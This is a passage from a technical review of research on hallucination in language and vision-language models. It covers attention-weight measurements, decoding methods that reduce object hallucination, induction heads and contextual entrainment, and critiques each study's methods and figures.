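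The pattern may also vary by model. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) compared correct and hallucinated answers from four models. Attention was more spread out in the hallucinated answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It was not more spread out in those from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, but in most heads tokens gave more weight to their own position. These results are averages over whole answers, and Jalilifard and colleagues aimed to count an answer as hallucinated even if only a small part was wrong, so much of the text in the hallucinated answers may be true. Attention is also more spread out in longer answers, which could account for some of the difference in Llama and Mistral.

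All these studies concern attention from hallucinated tokens, or from answers that contain them. They may show how a falsehood arises, but not whether the model gives it extra weight afterwards.

### The first hallucinated token and the ones after it

The first token of a hallucinated passage can be easier to detect than the rest. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) examined the RAGTruth outputs of Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models. They recomputed each model's probabilities for the possible next tokens and measured how well the model's uncertainty distinguished hallucinated tokens from others. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens were hard to detect this way.

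The study measured output probabilities, so its result is not evidence for or against any claim about attention. The result is consistent with the idea that beginning a false claim makes the rest of it probable. *Reliability Scales Inversely* similarly found that entropy jumps at the start of a false claim and then partly falls. But true claims may show the same pattern. For example, entropy may be high at a person's first name and low at the surname, whether or not the model has named the right person.

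Snel and Oh checked how uncertainty changes with position in supported text, but they counted positions from near the start of a response, not from the start of each name or phrase. An experimenter would have to compare false names with true ones of the same length to see whether falsehood makes a difference. The result also varied a lot between responses, so even the first token is not a dependable warning.

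### Sixteen rounds of added context

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave TruthfulQA questions to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters over 16 rounds. The first round contained only the question, and each later round added a snippet of context written by GPT-4o. One series of snippets contained relevant information with a few subtle errors. The other series is harder to interpret, because the abstract calls it deliberately misleading while the description of the data calls it factual but unrelated to the question.

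The reported hallucination rate started high and rose. With relevant snippets, it went from 78 to about 90 per cent in Llama3.2-1B. In the other series, it reached 100 per cent in every model within a few rounds. These figures are probably weak evidence about the models. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a name or number missing from the reference answers, so mentioning an added snippet could be enough. From the seventh round on, the published table gives Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B hallucination rates that are identical to four decimal places. That would be very surprising for two different models, but it might happen if the program scored the shared context together with each model's answer.

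Wei and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far attention had moved from its pattern in the first round. This measure ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.693) for distributions that do not overlap. The divergence was already between 0.67 and 0.68 after one snippet and reached 0.69 in all six models. They call this levelling-off "attention locking" and argue that hallucinations become resistant to correction beyond this point.

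A simpler explanation is that the measure had reached its maximum. To compare prompts of different lengths, Wei and colleagues filled the missing positions in the shorter one with values close to zero, so any weight on the added text counts as a change. If attention were perfectly even in both prompts, lengthening the prompt from 15 to 1,500 tokens would give a divergence of 0.67. A series of equally long, accurate snippets would have shown how much of the change this length confound explains. The study tracks the whole distribution of attention, so it does not separately measure attention from or to hallucinated tokens.

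### Attention to hallucinated tokens

Published measurements of attention to a model's false text seem very scarce. The clearest comes from Ogasa and Arase, whose detector uses the average weight that each output token receives from later positions. To correct for length, they multiply every weight from position i by i, because even attention at that position gives each token a weight of 1/i. A token that always gets an even share then scores 1 wherever it appears. Their full detector adds two more features, for how varied the attention to a token is and how widely the token itself attends.

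The average attention to each token was nearly as useful on its own for detecting hallucinated tokens as all three features together. It gave an F1 of 0.54 in descriptions of businesses, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 0.41 in summaries, compared with 0.43. Flagging every token would give less than 0.08 in either task, because only 3 to 4 per cent of the tokens are hallucinated. Attention to hallucinated tokens therefore differs from attention to other tokens in a way that a classifier can learn.

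Ogasa and Arase do not report whether hallucinated tokens get more weight or less. In the invented example that motivates their method, a false number gets less weight because the rest of the sentence does not attend to it. The classifier receives a separate value for every head, so it can combine heads that give hallucinated tokens more weight with heads that give them less.

The result also does not show that the heads respond to falsehood. Names and numbers are easy to get wrong and may receive more or less attention than other words, so a classifier could partly be recognising kinds of words. The correction for length works fully only when attention is spread evenly, and the last tokens of a text receive attention only from nearby tokens. The weights also come from Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B processing outputs that other models had written, and may differ from those a model gives its own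 mistakes while it is writing.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* also measured attention to false claims, but compared them only with one another. A direct test would need three versions of a claim, one with a false name, one with a true name, and one with a true but unexpected name. The third is needed because a head may respond to unexpected names rather than false ones.

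## Attention weights measured in models that describe images

A vision-language model describes images or answers questions about them. An image encoder, a separate network, turns the picture into a series of vectors called image tokens, which a language model reads along with the text. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied example, the context starts with 35 tokens of system prompt and 576 image tokens, followed by the user's instruction and the model's own output. Because the image and the model's output occupy separate positions, a researcher can add up the attention weight on each.

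The lookback ratio relies on a document and its summary occupying separate positions, as an image and its caption do. But a summary repeats words from its source, whereas a caption shares no tokens with the image. Object names are also easy to check, because people have already labelled the objects in thousands of images. One difficulty is that a model attending to its own text can still get visual information from it, because the caption's tokens have already attended to the image.

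### Counting objects that are not there

The usual score is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A program searches each caption for 80 kinds of object and their synonyms. It counts an object as hallucinated if it appears neither in the image's labels nor in the captions that people wrote for the image. There are two versions of the score:

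CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

If ten captions mention 50 objects, and three of the captions contain five hallucinated ones between them, CHAIR_I is 10 per cent and CHAIR_S is 30 per cent.

A model can improve both CHAIR scores by naming fewer objects in its captions. Researchers therefore also report recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions, and F1, which combines recall with the share of mentions that are correct. CHAIR does not measure wrong colours, wrong positions or any object outside the 80 kinds it covers.

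### Attention to the image over the course of a caption

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, had eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters describe 500 images in detail. For each generated token, they added up the weight on the image tokens and averaged it over all heads. From the first twentieth of a caption to the last, the image's share of attention fell by 53 to 80 per cent in seven models and by 26 per cent in the eighth, InstructBLIP. Depending on the model, 91.1 to 99.5 per cent of heads gave the image less weight in the last fifth of the caption than in the first. Tu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Reallocation*, found that the weight on Qwen2-VL's own output rose while the weight on the image fell.

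Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing length of the text, but length alone does not explain the figures. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, and each word were one token, LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image would fall by about 13 per cent over its average caption of 84 words. InstructBLIP has only 32 image tokens, so its share would fall by about 74 per cent over 92 words. The measured share fell by more than half in LLaVA-1.5 and fell least in InstructBLIP. The heads must therefore also give more weight to some text tokens than to image tokens, to different degrees in different models.

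Hallucinated objects came later in the caption than real ones, by 4.8 to 21.8 per cent of its length, and the models gave the image 0.1 to 9.7 per cent less attention when naming them. This small gap in attention may mostly reflect the objects' position. Averaged over the eight models, the image's share of attention was 17.9 per cent in the first half of the caption and 13.8 per cent in the second. If the share fell in a straight line, the later position would lower it by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The image's average share was 20.0 per cent when the models named real objects, so that would be a relative drop of about 2 to 9 per cent, close to the reported range.

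The average for hallucinated objects was 17.8 per cent, a drop of 11 per cent, so position may not explain everything. But objects mentioned late in a caption may also be smaller or harder to see. A better test would compare real and hallucinated objects of similar size at the same point in a caption.

### Summary tokens

In *OPERA* (2023), Huang, Dong and colleagues found that a few of a model's own tokens, often punctuation marks, received a high attention weight from nearly every token after them. They called these summary tokens because the tokens seemed to collect information from the preceding text and pass it on. Hallucinations were more common after such tokens, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was relying on the summary and neglecting the image.

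OPERA is a decoding method that penalises this pattern. For each candidate text in a beam search, it multiplies the attention weights among the most recent tokens by a constant, typically 50. It then calculates a score for each token by multiplying together the scaled weights that the token has received. If four later tokens each give a token a weight of 0.1, its score is (50 × 0.1)⁴ = 625. If they each give it 0.01, the score is only about 0.06. The highest score becomes a penalty on the candidate. If the same token keeps getting the highest score, OPERA returns to that token and tries a different continuation.

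Tu and colleagues compared OPERA with ordinary beam search in five models.

| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object: beam search | OPERA | F1: beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8% | 48.6% | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.0% | 40.4% | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.4% | 28.6% | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Shikra | 57.0% | 38.4% | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 58.2% | 50.8% | 73.1 | 72.2 |

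OPERA reduced hallucination in every model, but F1 also fell. A larger share of the object mentions was correct, so the lower F1 means the captions left out more of the real objects. Yang and colleagues likewise found that OPERA shortened captions from 153 to 136 words on average and lowered recall by three percentage points, although their baseline was a model that always takes the most probable token.

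Like the lookback detector, OPERA only selects between texts, so its success does not show that attention to summary tokens causes hallucination. It is also poor evidence that false text gets extra weight, because a summary token can be a full stop, which is neither true nor false.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intervening Anchor Token* that penalising summary tokens is unnecessary. They agree that models hallucinate when they rely too much on a few tokens, which they call anchor tokens, but they attribute this to the query and key matrices. They replace softmax with a straight-line approximation and calculate the probability that a token's score falls in the range where the token passes on information. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, this probability tended to be higher for captions with hallucinations.

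In Tang and colleagues' theory, the probability depends on a token's relative position and on the eigenvalues of a matrix that combines the query and key matrices with the covariance of the tokens. A few positions dominate if the eigenvalues cluster around a nonzero value, while all positions contribute about equally if the eigenvalues have a mean of zero and moderate variance. Some concentration is useful, because a model that always attended evenly would struggle to tell its inputs apart. Their method, TAME, therefore adjusts the variance of the eigenvalues while the model writes. It needs no additional candidates and takes no extra time.

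*Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of captions with a hallucinated object was 51.0 per cent with beam search, 47.0 per cent with OPERA and 41.3 per cent with TAME. Recall was 75.2, 78.5 and 74.4 per cent respectively. The penalty is unnecessary in the sense that another method can also reduce hallucination, but this does not refute OPERA's diagnosis, which TAME largely shares. TAME's theory assumes that tokens are independent random draws, which is not true of words in a sentence. It also gives no reason to expect extra weight on false text, because in this theory a true word and a false one at the same position are equally likely to pass on information.

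### When the model's own words have too little influence

Zhang and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They find that hallucinations occur when the model's earlier output has too little influence on the next token. Their measure, which they call saliency, multiplies each attention weight A by a gradient:

saliency = |A · ∂L/∂A|

L is the loss for the token, which is high when the model gives that token a low probability. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if the weight changed, so multiplying the weight by the gradient estimates how much removing the weight would affect the loss. A weight of 0.30 with a gradient of 0.1 gives 0.03, less than the 0.10 from a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 2. Saliency is therefore a closer measure of influence than attention weight. But because saliency is an absolute value, it does not show whether the earlier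 token made the next one more or less likely.

The researchers calculated the saliency of the immediately preceding token for about 12,000 generated tokens, which people had labelled as correct or hallucinated.

| Model | Average saliency before correct tokens | Before hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| InternVL-7B | 0.51 | 0.22 |

In the examples they show, the attention maps of correct and hallucinated tokens look alike, but the saliency maps differ clearly. They conclude that a model hallucinates when it "forgets" what it has just written.

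Some of this gap may come from differences between kinds of words, as may the drop in attention to the preceding token at hallucinated tokens in text-only models. Comparing hallucinated nouns with correct nouns would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues also show a hallucination with high saliency, which they attribute to the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

The researchers then tried to strengthen the influence of recent output. One method, LocoRE, multiplies the attention weights on the most recent output tokens by 1.15. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 48.0 to 38.4 per cent. Another method, which rejects candidate tokens when the saliency of the earlier output is low, lowered the share to 36.5 per cent. Combining the two lowered it to 35.6 per cent. But when the researchers kept the rejection step and doubled the attention weights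 instead of multiplying them by 1.15, the share rose to 50.2 per cent. Increasing attention to recent output therefore seems to help only when the increase is small.

### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements can all be correct, because *IKOD* and *Attention Reallocation* measure attention weight, whereas saliency estimates influence. OPERA's summary tokens may also be several sentences back, while the saliency figures concern the token just before the current one. Late in a caption, a model could give a large weight to a much earlier full stop while the word it has just written has little influence. Its total attention to its own text would then be high, and the saliency of the preceding token would be low.

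Two interventions that reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B are harder to reconcile, because they can change the same attention weight in opposite directions. Tu and colleagues take attention away from output tokens whose weight is above average and give it to the image. LocoRE increases attention to recent output tokens, which often have above-average weights.

One explanation may be that LocoRE takes no attention away from the image. This depends on whether the weights must still add up to 1 after the change, which the published description leaves unclear. A small disturbance of either kind might also make the model omit the objects it assigns the lowest probability. Changing the same weights by random amounts would test whether the direction of the change matters.

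None of these studies separated the model's earlier output into true and false statements, so they cannot show whether the model gives its mention of an invented handbag more attention than its mention of a real car, or whether mentioning the handbag leads to further errors.

### A false conversation about an image

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a false statement about an image leads models to make further errors. They showed models an image and a conversation containing a false statement about it, then asked a question whose answer was visible in the image. The performance of open-source models fell by at least 31 per cent, and the models made false claims that they would not have made without the conversation.

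This result supports the claim that false text can cause further errors. In the earlier experiment that replaced the first wrong fact in an answer, the models rarely had the correct information. Here the correct evidence was always in the context, and the models could often use it when the conversation contained no falsehoods. However, the researchers wrote the falsehoods, so the effect may differ in size for errors that a model makes on its own.

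The drop in performance does not show that the false statement received extra attention, since a model may treat the conversation as evidence. Zhong and colleagues also tested a remedy that adjusts the model's predictions using a second set made with more direct access to the image. This removed more than 24 per cent of the snowballed errors. The image can therefore partly counteract the false text, but because the remedy adjusts predictions, the result does not show what role attention plays.

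### Moving attention to the image

AttnReal, a method by Tu and colleagues, changes the attention weights directly. In a context of 1,000 tokens, where the average weight is 0.001, a full stop in the model's output might have a weight of 0.10. AttnReal might multiply that weight by 0.7 and divide the 0.03 it removes equally among the image tokens. In one example, a model was about to mention people in a picture that showed only cars and buildings. As the researchers moved more attention to the image, "people" became less likely, and at a factor of 0.7 "car" became more likely than "people".

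In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a strong setting cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 47.0 to 23.0 per cent, and CHAIR_I from 14.3 to 5.3 per cent. F1 rose only from 77.1 to 77.3. If the share of correct mentions is 100 per cent minus CHAIR_I, recall must have fallen from about 70 to 65 per cent, meaning that the captions also mentioned somewhat fewer real objects. With even stronger settings, F1 fell as the model described only the most prominent objects. Tu and colleagues chose their settings to match the best F1 of competing methods, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

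AttnReal takes attention from the text and gives it to the image in one step, so its results cannot show which of the two changes matters. *IKOD* provides some evidence. Its method merges neighbouring text tokens by averaging their keys and values, so fewer of them compete with the image for attention. It then adds the predictions from this compressed context to the model's ordinary ones. Across the eight models, CHAIR_I fell from 10.1 to 8.0 per cent, although the captions became longer.

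Yang and colleagues also tried another way of choosing which tokens to merge. Their preferred version raised attention to the image by 6.2 percentage points where models had hallucinated. The alternative raised it by only 2.4 points, but CHAIR_I still fell to 8.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore occurred with less than half of the extra attention, so it may come partly from blurring the earlier text rather than from greater attention to the image.

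A fixed increase in attention to the image can also create errors. In *SAVAA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a factor of 1.2 while LLaVA-NeXT-7B described 200 images, and had GPT-5-mini check the descriptions token by token. The increase corrected many hallucinations but left others in place and introduced new ones. A stronger increase fixed most of those left in place, so the factor of 1.2 was too weak at some points and too strong at others.

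*SAVAA* adjusts the factor at every step. It estimates the risk of hallucination from the model's uncertainty and from how strongly the image tokens support the word the model has just written. The higher the risk, the larger the factor for the next word. SAVAA also weakens attention to the user's prompt. The table compares the share of captions with a hallucinated object under SAVAA and under PAI, an older method that applies the same increase throughout.

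| Model | No intervention | PAI | SAVAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.8% | 39.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.4% | 45.6% | 34.4% |

PAI made two of the three models worse, although in the tests by Tu and colleagues it had lowered the share in the older LLaVA-1.5-7B from 47.0 to 29.6 per cent. Its success in one model therefore may not carry over to others. PAI also contrasts the model's predictions with predictions made without the image, so its results don't isolate the effect of attention.

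F1 stayed about the same with SAVAA, so the improvement does not seem to come from leaving out real objects. However, the method multiplies the attention scores before softmax, when they can be negative. Multiplying a negative score by 1.2 lowers it, so the formula does not guarantee more attention to every image token.

Zhang and colleagues also tried weakening attention to all text, apparently including the model's own output, rather than only to the user's prompt. This produced the fewest hallucinations, but F1 dropped noticeably. A model also needs its own text to keep track of which objects it has already mentioned and to continue the sentence.

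## Switching off attention heads that copy from the context

To test whether an attention head causes a mistake, researchers can set its output to zero and check whether the mistake disappears. They have run many of these experiments on heads that copy from the context, because copying is the simplest way for a falsehood to spread from one sentence to the next.

### How an induction head works

Suppose an answer contains the invented name "Shoichi Tanaka", and the model has just written "Shoichi" a second time. Two heads in different layers can together make "Tanaka" the likely next token.

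1. At the position of "Tanaka", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it. It adds to the residual stream the information that this token was "Shoichi".
2. At the second "Shoichi", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches keys containing this information. Most of its attention therefore goes to "Tanaka", the token that followed the first "Shoichi".
3. The later head reads the value at that position, and its output raises the score of "Tanaka" as the next token.

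The later head is an induction head. Elhage and colleagues described such pairs in small transformers in 2021, and in 2022 Olsson and colleagues linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The mechanism depends only on matching tokens, so it would copy a real engineer's name the same way.

Sabry and Belz (2025) point out in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* that a head can show this attention pattern without the model depending on it. They trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others on a mixture of ordinary text and random strings that each appeared twice in a row. They then zeroed the strongest induction heads in each layer and tested the models on simple tasks with examples, such as capitalising a word. Models trained on ordinary text lost 14.6 to 22.6 per cent of their accuracy. Those trained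 with repeated strings lost only 4.9 to 14.5 per cent, although the two smaller ones had developed induction heads in earlier layers. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on the repeated strings created spare heads that could do the same work. The results are noisy, since zeroing random heads raised one model's accuracy by 17 per cent.

### Examples with false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for induction heads that copy errors. In 14 tasks, such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic, they gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to classify. In one condition the labels were consistently wrong, as in a list that labels tomatoes and garlic as sports. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, classified 65.5 per cent of items correctly after correct labels and 37.4 per cent after false ones. In tasks with more than two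 labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples suggested, so its errors were not just random.

To see where in the network this happens, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy rose similarly after correct and false labels. The two then diverged, usually between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, and accuracy after false labels fell, so stopping the computation early gave better answers than completing it. The researchers also zeroed either the attention heads or the feed-forward networks in the later layers of three models.

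| Model | False labels: nothing zeroed | Late heads zeroed | Late feed-forward networks zeroed | Correct labels: nothing zeroed | Late heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

Late heads clearly matter in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, zeroing them did not help.

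Halawi and colleagues then scored each attention head in GPT-J by the total weight it gives from the item being classified to the labels of examples in the same class, minus the average for the other classes. If the item is a beet, and a head gives 0.6 to the labels that follow vegetables and 0.1 to those that follow each of two other classes, its score is 0.5. Zeroing the five heads with the highest scores, about 1 per cent of the total, shrank the gap in accuracy between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false ones by 38.9 per cent on average, which would reduce a gap of 28 points to about 17. Accuracy with correct labels hardly changed, and zeroing five random heads had little effect.

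The five heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was close to zero. A logit is the score that softmax turns into a probability. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7 if the other logits stay the same.

Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads, but the score used to select them does not depend on the labels being false. A head that copies the label of any similar example would score just as highly on a correctly labelled list. Removing such a head would improve accuracy on a falsely labelled list and do little harm on a correctly labelled one, if the model can classify the item on its own. The experiment is therefore consistent with the claim that attention draws on false text as readily as true text, but it does not test whether false labels get more weight.

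It is also debatable whether following the labels is a mistake. Someone who consistently labels vegetables as sports may want the model to do the same.

Zeroing the five heads left most of the gap in place. Other components may contribute to it, or zeroing may itself have lowered accuracy. Halawi and colleagues suggest avoiding this second problem by replacing a head's output with its average.

### Contextual entrainment

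An induction head of this kind needs a repeated cue, such as the second "Shoichi". In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a broader effect that they named contextual entrainment. Any token from the context becomes more likely, even without a repeated cue and even if it has nothing to do with the question. Some heads make earlier tokens less likely, so entrainment is a net effect.

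Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 15 kinds of fact, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit. They put a short text before each question and measured how it changed the model's predictions. The text before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, for example, could be a true statement about bananas, a true statement about Canada's capital, or the single word "Promotion". The table gives average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B.

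| Text before the question | Token from that text: before | After | Correct answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement of the same kind | 0.48% | 3% | 39% | 47% |
| True statement of another kind | 0.008% | 0.25% | 38% | 35% |
| One random word | 0.034% | 0.35% | 38% | 34% |

Tokens with an initial probability of 0.001 to 0.1 per cent could become 10 to 100 times as likely. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, a random word became 100 times as likely on average. A random word is neither true nor false, so entrainment can occur without any judgement about truth.

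On average, the mentioned token remained far less likely than the correct answer. A statement of the same kind even helped, perhaps because it clarified the question. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, its top continuations included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia, they included "Spanish".

### Comparing true statements with false ones

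Niu and colleagues also tested whether the truth of a statement affects entrainment. The model read either that Japan is in Asia or that Japan is in Africa, and then a question about which continent Greece is in. The false statement raised the logit of "Africa" more than the true statement raised the logit of "Asia", and their other comparisons showed the same pattern. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

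Of these tests, this one most directly checks whether false text counts for more than true text, because the two sentences have the same form and position and neither answers the question. However, it measures influence on the output, not attention weight. The heads may attend more to "Africa" than to "Asia", or attend equally to both and pass on a stronger signal from "Africa".

Surprise could also explain the difference, since "Africa" is unexpected for a model that knows where Japan is. Training may have taught some heads to pass on unexpected tokens more strongly, because an unusual name that has already appeared in a document is more likely to appear again than general knowledge would suggest. Such heads would respond the same way to a surprising but true statement.

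Facts that a model usually gets wrong could separate the two explanations. In Akarlar's experiment, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B usually named Yangon instead of Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar. For this model, the true statement is more surprising than the false one. Mentioning Yangon should therefore have the larger effect if falsity strengthens entrainment, and mentioning Naypyidaw should have the larger effect if surprise does. An experimenter would need many such facts, and the model would need at least some information about the right answer.

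### How entrainment changes with model size

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models and six Pythia models. They fitted a power law, aNᵇ, to the rise in the mentioned token's logit, where N is the number of parameters. A slope b of −0.33 means a model ten times as large shows about half the effect, and a slope of 0.22 means it shows about 1.7 times the effect.

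| Text before the question | Slope, Cerebras-GPT | Slope, Pythia | Rise in logit, Cerebras-GPT 111M | Cerebras-GPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | −0.33 | −0.26 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| True statement of the same kind | −0.14 | −0.09 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| True statement of another kind | +0.09 | +0.08 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| One random word | +0.22 | +0.16 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models filter out false claims better but copy irrelevant tokens more. They suggest that two processes strengthen as models get larger, one that copies whatever is in the context and one that suppresses what conflicts with the model's knowledge. They did not examine attention heads, so it is unknown whether different heads carry out the two processes.

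The false statement had a larger effect than the true one in the three smallest Cerebras-GPT models, but a smaller effect in the other four, which have at least 1.3 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Niu and colleagues, whose models were mostly larger than that, but the two studies used different kinds of false statement. Kukreja and colleagues put statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital, so a model's stored knowledge of the answer could counteract the statement. In Niu and colleagues' prompts, the false statement was about a different subject from the question, such as Japan when the question was about Greece, so knowledge of the answer did not bear on whether the statement was true.

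About a third of the decline for false statements also comes from a higher starting point. Without any context, the logit of the false answer rose from 3.65 in the smallest model to 6.19 in the largest, perhaps because larger models have learned that Munich is at least a German city. The rest of the decline comes from the logit after the false statement, which fell from 13.35 to 8.49.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found a different trend for whole sentences. They put a statement before a question and measured how much more likely the model became to answer with that statement. In four model families, this effect shrank for true statements as the models got larger, but grew slightly for false ones.

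The unit of measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and Chu calculated the probability of each token given the earlier tokens of the same sentence. When "Tokyo is part of" appears a second time, an ordinary induction head can supply "France". A larger model could therefore be less likely to begin a false answer but better at completing it. The models also differ, since Llama 2, Qwen and Gemma are newer than Cerebras-GPT and Pythia and were trained differently.

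The three studies use "counterfactual" for rather different comparisons.

| Study | True statement | False statement | Question about | Which statement had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Japan is in Asia | Japan is in Africa | Greece | The false one |
| Kukreja and colleagues | France's capital is Paris | Germany's capital is Munich | Germany | The false one in the smallest models, the true one in larger ones |
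| Liu and Chu | Paris is in France | Tokyo is in France | Tokyo | The false one reduced accuracy more in five of six models |

Only Niu and colleagues keep the subject of the statement the same. In the other two studies, only the false statement is presented as an answer to the question, so its effect may come from its relevance as much as from its falsity.

### Finding entrainment heads with a mask

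Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the heads that copy from the context. They selected heads by their effect on the output, whereas Halawi and colleagues started from an attention pattern. The model has 1,024 heads, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets to switch off, too many to try one by one. Niu and colleagues therefore used differentiable masking, which turns the search into a training problem.

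1. The program gives every head a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0, and a trainable number that sets how likely the switch is to be on.
2. It draws a setting for each switch, with some randomness, and runs the model on prompts that contain a distracting statement.
3. It calculates a loss from the logit of the distracting token minus that of the correct answer. A second term in the loss discourages switching off more heads than necessary.
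4. It adjusts the trainable numbers to reduce the loss. A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth version that can take values in between.

The researchers trained a separate mask for each kind of fact on 80 per cent of the examples, and kept 10 per cent for the final test. Each mask switched off between 30 and 110 heads, or 2.9 to 10.7 per cent of the total. The mask for capital cities switched off 36 heads, with the following average results.

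| | All heads on, no statement | All heads on, distracting statement | 36 heads off, no statement | 36 heads off, distracting statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The statement raised the distracting token's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. These heads are therefore necessary for most of the effect in this task. However, the correct answer had an average rank of 1 in all four conditions, so the intervention had no wrong answers to correct.

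In one example, the model was given the statement that Germany's capital is Moscow and then had to name Nigeria's. "Berlin" became the second most likely token and "Moscow" the fourth. With the heads switched off, the two tokens fell to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" does not appear in the prompt, so these heads must do more than copy. They also seem to pass on answers associated with the words in the context, as in the associative memory that Jiang and colleagues proposed.

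The masks also did more than undo entrainment. For capitals, the correct answer's lead over the distracting token was 10.76 with no statement, 7.69 with one, and 13.20 with the statement and the heads off. The lead grew even more for the outside colours of fruit, from about 3 without a statement to 13.82 after masking. The training rewarded any increase in this lead, so the mask may also have switched off heads that normally raise the scores of other plausible colours. Niu and colleagues suspect that entrainment heads are part of the general mechanism for solving a task.

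The method's choice of heads depends partly on chance. In five repeat runs for capitals, it selected between 60 and 96 heads, compared with the original 36. Any two of these runs had 32 to 55 per cent of their combined heads in common, whereas random selection would have given 3 to 5 per cent. There is no single definitive set, possibly because some heads can take over from others.

Niu and colleagues report that removing the 36 heads had little effect on other abilities. Arithmetic was unaffected, and accuracy in spelling correction and translation fell by at most three percentage points. The evidence on other facts is weaker. When only the model's first choice counted, accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell from 72.0 to 54.5 per cent, while accuracy at naming a country's language rose from 37.0 to 60.3 per cent. The researchers discount this measure because some questions have several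 right answers, and prefer to check whether the right answer is among the model's top three or top ten. But a landmark usually has only one right country, so their reason does not explain the fall in that score. The altered model's top-three and top-ten figures also match each other for all 15 kinds of fact, which suggests an error in the table.

### Heads that serve several kinds of fact

Switching off the heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals also helped with some other facts. For the largest city in a country, it raised the correct answer's lead from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as the mask trained for that task did. For company headquarters, it raised the lead only from 3.94 to 6.81, while the mask trained for that task raised it to 14.68.

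Liu and Chu looked for common heads more systematically. They trained masks for 16 kinds of fact in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their loss penalised changes to the model's predictions when given the question alone. They selected the heads that at least half of a model's 16 masks had switched off, which came to 2 to 4 per cent of all heads. Every statement in these tests was true but concerned a different subject from the question.

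| Heads switched off | Entrainment to the statement | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads for the particular kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Entrainment here is the average rise in the log-probability of each token in the statement. A rise of 2.02 makes a typical token about 7.5 times as likely, and a rise of 1.11 makes it about three times as likely. Measured in log-probability, the shared heads therefore account for nearly half of the effect, and random heads account for almost none.

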